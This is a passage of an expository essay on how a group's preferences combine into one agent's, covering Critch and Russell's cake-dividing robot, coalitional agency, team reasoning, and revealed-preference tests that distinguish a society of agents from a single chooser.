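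Members also have a reason to lie about their utilities. If sausage is unavailable, David can claim that anchovy is worth 6 to him instead of 3. The total for anchovy then rises from 4 to 7, and he gets his favourite.

Ngo proposes an alternative, coalitional agency, in which the members agree on procedures that each does best by following, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. He suggests a larger agent might use prediction markets to settle what its members believe, auctions to choose actions and votes to choose goals. He calls the idea tentative and admits that such a procedure may have no beliefs or goals in the usual sense.

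Critics replied that members who bargain well will want an outcome that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else, and that agents who maximise a weighted sum reach such outcomes. One added that even a lopsided sum can suit both sides before they know who will benefit. If Alice and Bob are equally likely to be cheaper to supply with cake, each may expect more from a rule that always supplies the cheaper one than from equal shares. Ngo answered that the rule encourages both to misreport their costs, and that whoever gets nothing will want to leave. The dispute is therefore largely about how far members can trust one another's reports and promises.

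In a later paper, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) study when joining a group benefits every member, under one particular definition of benefit. They describe an agent by the probabilities it gives to outcomes, and define its utility from an outcome as the logarithm of that outcome's probability. The group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, which they convert back into probabilities. They prove that two members with different probabilities can't both benefit if there are only two outcomes, but can if there are three or more.

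Suppose one person gives dinner a probability of 69.9%, a concert 30% and a football match 0.1%, and the other swaps the last two numbers. Combining the logarithms of their probabilities with equal weights gives dinner about 95%. This raises each person's expected utility from −0.62 to −0.53, because it nearly eliminates anything that either one strongly dislikes. Averaging the probabilities instead would lower it to −1.47, since each person would have a 15% chance of the event they dislike. Lee and colleagues prove that such averaging can never benefit some members without harming others.

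### When the members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities in each lottery. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses a bet to show what happens when they disagree. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

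They could tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet and only 20 from an equal split, so both prefer the bet. But no fixed weights on their utilities would make the robot choose the bet. If Alice's utility has weight r and Bob's 1 − r, the robot compares 30r for giving her everything, 20 for splitting, and 30(1 − r) for giving him everything. Splitting is best if r is between ⅓ and ⅔. Outside that range, one of them gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If r is exactly ⅓ or ⅔, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but one person would still expect no more than 20.

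Mongin (1995) proved in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation* that if the members' beliefs or utilities differ enough, a group that maximises expected utility and respects unanimity must in some sense follow a single member. Under a stricter version of unanimity, even following a single member is impossible unless the members share either their beliefs or their utilities.

Critch and Russell keep the unanimity requirement but let the members' weights change. They prove that, under an efficient plan, the robot multiplies each member's initial weight by the probability that member assigned to what the robot has since observed, and evaluates each member's outcomes using that member's own beliefs. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 9 to 1. Alice's share of the total weight is then 0.9, which is above ⅔, so she gets the cake. If they had been only 60%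 sure of their predictions, her share would be 0.6 and the robot would split the cake. They would also prefer to split it, because the bet would then be worth only 18 to each.

If the members share the same beliefs, every observation multiplies all their weights by the same number, so the ratios never change and Harsanyi's formula applies again. If their beliefs differ, small differences compound. When one member gives a probability of 60% to each of ten events that occur and another gives 50%, the first member's relative weight grows about sixfold. The group still has a consistent plan, but its priorities depend on what has happened, much as market outcomes depend on who has become rich. Critch and Russell note that the plan works only if members who lose their bets still uphold it.

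It's less clear that a group should honour such bets. The bet gives Alice and Bob a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while splitting the cake gives them 40. Both expect to gain from the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the colour.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two men about to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, and each is 85% sure that he will win. Both expect 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from fighting, so both support the duel. A society that weighted their utilities equally would value the duel at 1 − 5 = −4 whoever won. A society whose belief lay between theirs would favour it only if it adopted one man's view of his chances almost unchanged and gave his opponent's utility less than 2.5% as much weight as his.

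In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2016) objects to treating agreement as binding when people agree for different reasons. Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the group to follow its members only when they agree on the probabilities of all the outcomes involved. They prove that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its belief a weighted sum of their beliefs. Such a group has one fixed utility function again. With equal weights, it splits the cake and disapproves of the duel.

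The better approach depends on what the group's ranking is for. Partners drafting a contract will not sign one that ignores a bet they both want. But someone judging what is good for two people has much less reason to count an agreement that would disappear if the two compared their evidence and came to share a belief.

### Preferences that belong to the team

Even the restricted form of unanimity assumes that a group's preferences must come from those of its members. Sugden (2000), in *Team Preferences*, starts from an apparent counterexample, in which his family plans a summer holiday. The family begins with common understandings that it prefers self-catering accommodation to hotels and hotels to campsites, and that it likes walks of about six miles on well-marked but uncrowded paths. These understandings save the family from working out everyone's tastes each time it chooses.

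A group's preferences need not match what any member would choose alone. Gilbert (2001), in *Collective preferences, obligations, and rational choice*, gives the example of someone whose ideal walk would follow rougher and less well-marked paths "than we prefer as a family". Every member could conceivably want rough paths in private while the family preferred marked ones. The family's ranking would then contradict the unanimity relation, and Harsanyi's theorem would not apply to it. Hänni also allows for this possibility and thinks it likely for a mind made of subagents.

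Such a family may simply be mistaken about footpaths and change its mind once its members speak openly. But a team's preference can also guide agents to a good joint outcome when their individual preferences would not. In the coordination game, both agents prefer (A, A) to (B, B), but an agent who asks "what should I do?" can only answer that it depends on what the other does. An agent who asks "what should we do?" finds that (A, A) is best for the team and so plays A. The same reasoning leads both agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where neither would cooperate if it reasoned only for itself.

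This looks like a single decision maker with one utility function, a picture Sugden later moved away from. In *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* (Sugden, 2014), team members aim at their common interests without maximising a common utility function, and they may coordinate by following existing practices.

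## Can an observer tell a society from a single chooser?

A family may go on the same holiday whether its members reason as a team or each follow their own interests, and an outsider sees only where they go. Suppose an observer can widen or narrow each agent's options and record which joint states result, but doesn't know anyone's utilities. Could this observer tell whether a society or a single decision maker was choosing?

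A menu is the set of joint states available at one time. If two agents each have the strategies A and B, the observer can leave each agent with only A, only B, or both, which makes nine menus. Four menus contain one joint state, four contain two, and one contains all four.

A single chooser with a complete and transitive ranking satisfies properties alpha and beta, described earlier. It also satisfies property gamma, under which a state chosen from each of two sets is also chosen from their union.

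### Conditions for a society

Sprumont (2000), in *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, found the corresponding conditions for a society. The aim is to find a complete and transitive preference for each agent such that the states the society chooses from every menu are exactly the equilibria. This is possible if and only if the choices satisfy two conditions:

- **Persistence under contraction.** If the society chooses a state from a menu, it also chooses that state from any smaller menu that contains it. When only one agent has a choice, the society must also satisfy beta.
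- **Persistence under expansion.** If the society chooses a state from two menus, it also chooses that state from the merged menu, in which each agent has all its options from both.

The argument that these conditions are enough starts with the menus in which only one agent has a choice. On those menus, the conditions reduce to alpha, beta and gamma, as SangMok Lee notes in *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games* (2011). The choices therefore reveal how each agent ranks its own strategies for every combination of the other agents' strategies.

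If the society chooses a state from a larger menu, then by contraction it still chooses that state when all the agents but one lose their other options. So no agent wants to switch, and the state is an equilibrium. Conversely, the society chooses an equilibrium from every menu in which only one agent can switch away from it. Merging these menus gives the full menu, so by expansion the society also chooses the equilibrium from the full menu.

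### Two ways to tell them apart

Both a society and a single chooser satisfy alpha, but a society can violate beta when several agents have a choice. This happened in the earlier coordination game, where giving the row agent a third strategy eliminated one of the two equilibria but not the other.

Expansion can distinguish a single chooser from a society. Suppose one person controls both strategies in the coordination game and maximises the shared payoff. This person picks (B, B) over (B, A) when the row strategy is fixed at B, and (B, B) over (A, B) when the column strategy is fixed at B. But from the full menu, the person picks only (A, A), whereas a society's choices would still include (B, B).

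This person has not violated gamma, because (A, A) is not among the three states in the two small menus. It appears only when the menus are merged, since reaching it from (B, B) requires two switches.

### One set of choices, several explanations

In other cases the observer cannot tell a society from a single chooser. A menu with exactly two states gives one agent two options and every other agent one, so the two states differ only in that agent's choice. No menu can therefore offer only (cooperate, cooperate) and (defect, defect), because those states differ in both agents' choices.

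In the earlier society of ten agents with two strategies each, one-agent menus let an observer directly compare only about 1% of the pairs of states. Larger menus contain both states of the other pairs, but an observer learns nothing more from them if the agents play equilibria, because the choices from one-agent menus determine all the others, as the proof above shows.

The following table lists the payoffs in three games. The first is the prisoner's dilemma. The second is the version that gives each agent a bonus of 10 whenever the other defects. In the third, one agent wins whatever the other loses.

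| State (row, column) | Prisoner's dilemma | With the bonus | Pure conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 9 | 10, 9 | −1, 1 |
| Defect, cooperate | 9, 0 | 9, 10 | 1, −1 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 11, 11 | 0, 0 |

All three games lead to the same choice from each of the nine menus. Yet both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection in the first game, prefer mutual defection in the second, and are indifferent in the third. A single chooser's ranking also fits these choices. So an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell whether the outcome is bad for the agents, or even whether there is more than one agent.

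Sprumont also asked when choices fit cooperation, that is, when agents choose exactly the maximal states of the unanimity relation. With two agents who choose one state from each menu, any behaviour that fits equilibrium also fits cooperation under some other preferences. The game with the bonus gives such preferences for the prisoner's dilemma, because its equilibrium is the best available state for both agents in every menu. The converse is false, because the person who controlled both strategies in the coordination game behaved like two cooperating agents with identical payoffs, and those choices violate expansion.

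Lee wanted to detect whether two agents are in direct competition without knowing their payoffs. In a zero-sum game, the equilibria must form a full rectangle, so if (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria, (A, B) and (B, A) are too. Lee proved that this is the only requirement a zero-sum game adds to Sprumont's two conditions.

The coordination game fails this test. The row agent prefers (A, A) to (B, A), and the column agent prefers (B, B) to (B, A). If their interests were opposed, the row agent would have to prefer (B, A) to (B, B). Continuing around the table gives

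(A, A) > (B, A) > (B, B) > (A, B) > (A, A)

for the row agent, which is a circle.

Lee suggests using the test in laboratories, where subjects may care about earning more than their opponent. If the money payoffs are symmetric, subjects who care only about the difference are playing a zero-sum game, even if the experimenter intended a different one. But a game can pass the test even when the players would gain from cooperating. The prisoner's dilemma passes because it has only one chosen state, and a single state is a rectangle.

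### When the observer sees less

These results assume that the observer sees the choices from every menu and all the equilibria in each. An earlier version of the paper by Lee (2009) gives an example of how they can fail when the observer sees fewer menus. The row agent can always choose between the strategies U and D, but the column agent has only two of the strategies L, M and R at a time.

| Column agent's options | Chosen state |
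|---|---|
| L, M | (U, L) |
| L, R | (U, R) |
| M, R | (D, M) |

Each agent's choices look consistent. But the first two rows show that the column agent prefers R to L and L to M when the row agent plays U, and that the row agent prefers U to D when the column agent plays R. So (U, R) is also an equilibrium of the last menu, and a society that chose all its equilibria would have chosen it.

If the observer sees only one equilibrium per menu, the contradiction disappears, since (D, M) could be one of two equilibria. *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* (Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2013) uses this weaker standard. It requires that every agent lose by switching away from an observed state, because otherwise a game with all payoffs equal to zero could explain any observation.

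Under this standard, some common experimental designs reveal little about the kind of game being played. Barman and colleagues prove that if an experimenter gives two players more and more options and sees a single equilibrium in each menu, a zero-sum game explains the results whenever any game does. The same is true if every two menus are either nested or have no state in common. The results can therefore require a more complicated explanation only if some menus partly overlap.

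### Purchases as evidence

Observers rarely control people's options outside a laboratory, but prices change what people can afford. As the example of Ann and Ben showed, a single consumer with fixed tastes would not buy one bundle when a second would have cost less, and later buy the second when the first would have cost less. With many consumers, though, one person's tastes may depend on what their neighbours buy.

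Deb (2009), in *A testable model of consumption with externalities*, explains that almost any purchases then fit an equilibrium, because a person's choices need to be consistent only across periods in which everyone else bought exactly the same things. Requiring an exact potential does not help when there are only two observations, but the requirement becomes informative if the potential must also be concave.

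Write Vₜ for the potential's value in period t, pₜ for the prices, and xₜⁱ for what consumer i buys. At an equilibrium, the potential rises with each good that i buys at a rate proportional to its price. Call the factor λₜⁱ. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so for any two periods s and t,

Vₛ ≤ Vₜ + the sum over all consumers i of λₜⁱ × (cost of xₛⁱ at prices pₜ − cost of xₜⁱ at prices pₜ).

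Deb proved that purchases fit a society with an increasing, concave potential exactly when some values of V and positive values of λ satisfy all these inequalities. A computer can check this quickly because the inequalities are linear in V and λ.

One of Deb's examples, with prices in dollars here, can distinguish such a society from a single buyer.

| | Prices of the two goods | First consumer buys | Second consumer buys |
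|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | $1 and $2 | 2 and 6, for $14 | 1 and 0, for $1 |
| Period 2 | $2 and $1 | 6 and 2, for $14 | 0 and 1, for $1 |

In each period, the pair spent $15, while their purchases from the other period would have cost $12. A single buyer with all the money would have had to prefer each set of purchases to the other, so one consistent set of preferences cannot explain the data. The first consumer's purchases alone show the same contradiction, so independent tastes cannot explain the data either.

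But two consumers with separate budgets and a common potential can produce these choices. The inequalities hold if V is 2 in period 1 and 1 in period 2, the first consumer's λ is ¼ in both periods, and the second consumer's λ is 1 in period 1 and 3 in period 2. A single buyer would need the same λ for both consumers, since otherwise moving a dollar from one to the other would raise V. The two consumers each act as if maximizing V, but they are not one decision maker because neither can spend the other's money.

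The test can also reject a common concave potential. Suppose that, at the same prices, each consumer has $7, and together they buy 2 units of the first good and 6 of the second in period 1, then 6 and 2 in period 2. Deb shows that no such potential fits these purchases, however the consumers divide the goods. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) presents the test for agents who respond to any outside signal that limits their choices the way prices do.

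### Testing firms and households

A specific theory of the agents' payoffs is easier to refute. *Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model* (Carvajal, Deb and colleagues, 2013) developed tests for firms that compete by choosing output. At a Cournot equilibrium, a firm's margin (price minus the cost of one more unit) equals its output times the rate at which the price falls as total output rises. That rate is the same for every firm, so a firm that sells half as much as its rival must have half the margin.

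Suppose two firms sell 1 and 2 units at a price of 10, and later 2 and 3 units at a price of 4. At first, the larger firm's margin was at most 10, so the smaller firm's was at most 5, and its cost for one more unit was at least 5. If costs have not changed and an extra unit never gets cheaper as output grows, the smaller firm later loses money on its last unit. It would do better to produce less, so the data contradict the model.

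Carvajal and colleagues applied their tests to the crude oil market and rejected Cournot behaviour. They took the recorded outputs as exact, and allowing for measurement error can reverse the result.

Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2023) assume less about payoffs, requiring only that an agent's best reply move in a consistent direction as the others' choices rise. They make no assumption about which equilibrium the agents play when there are several. They apply their test to firms deciding whether to enter a market.

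A household is a small society that economists have often treated as a single buyer, but data on couples' spending and work frequently contradict this. *Revealed preference analysis of noncooperative household consumption* (Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, 2010) tests two alternatives on survey data from Russia. In the first, the couple cooperate and choose so that neither could be made better off without hurting the other. In the second, each person maximises their own utility given what the other buys.

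Both models allow for goods that the couple share, such as heating, and goods that each consumes privately. Cherchye and colleagues show that passing the test for one model neither guarantees nor rules out passing the test for the other. In Sprumont's result, by contrast, equilibrium behaviour by two agents who choose one state per menu always fits cooperation too. Sprumont allows any preferences over joint states, while the household models assume that nobody cares about the other's private goods and that more of a good is never worse. These restrictions let an observer tell the two explanations apart. On the Russian data, the two tests were about equally good at detecting random behaviour.

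### An impartial selector

*A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* starts from the opposite position to Sprumont's observer. An imaginary, impartial selector knows every agent's preferences and selects a set of joint states, possibly empty, for each game. *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* proposes four axioms for the selector:

- **Joint dominance.** If every agent has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, select the state in which they all use such strategies.
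- **Invariance to strictly dominated strategies.** Removing a strategy that is always worse than some other strategy does not change the selection.
- **Independence of irrelevant strategies.** A selected state stays selected when other strategies disappear.
- **Merging consistency.** A state selected in two games is selected in the game that merges their strategies, as in Sprumont's expansion condition.

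The equilibria are the only selection that satisfies all four axioms, provided that the axioms also apply to the smaller games used in the proof. Suppose the selector picks a state in which some agent would gain by switching strategies. If we remove every strategy except those in that state and the one the agent would switch to, the selector still picks the original state, by independence. But the agent's original strategy is now dominated, so by invariance removing it should not change the selection. This is a contradiction, because the selected state includes that strategy.

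The proof of the other direction starts with an equilibrium and lets only one agent choose, while the others keep their equilibrium strategies. That agent's equilibrium strategy is then dominant, so the selector must include the equilibrium state. Merging these one-agent games one by one restores the full game, and the equilibrium is still selected.

With a single player, joint dominance and invariance are enough, because every best strategy is dominant and every other strategy is dominated. The two axioms about changing options matter only when the selector must connect different agents' choices. In the coordination game and its smaller menus, a rule that selects only the states that no group of agents could profitably leave together satisfies the other three axioms but violates merging. It selects (B, B) in both one-agent games but drops it from the full game, just as the person who controlled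 both strategies did.

The result covers games without equilibria, such as matching pennies. Sprumont's framework excludes these games because it requires a choice from every menu. The result's axioms concern what to select when preferences are known, so they give an outside observer no additional evidence about those preferences.

Brandl and Brandt (2024), in *An axiomatic characterization of Nash equilibrium*, allow agents to randomise and vary the payoffs as well as the options. They assume that the rule selects at least one joint state for every finite game, and that:

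- duplicating an action makes no difference except that the agent may divide its probability between the copies in any way;
- a state selected in two games is also selected when a coin toss decides between them after the agents have chosen;
- an agent with a dominant action plays it with some positive probability.

Only the set of all Nash equilibria, including mixed ones, satisfies these axioms across all finite games. For example, a rule that keeps only the best equilibrium violates at least one of the axioms for some finite games.

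In games that have an exact potential, however, a single decision maker can satisfy all three by selecting the states where the expected potential is highest. Copies of an action have the same potential, and switching to a dominant action always raises it. If a coin toss decides between two games, the potential of the combined game is the average of their potentials, so a state that maximises both potentials also maximises the average. In the coordination game, this rule selects only (A, A), although (B, B) and the mixed state are also equilibria.
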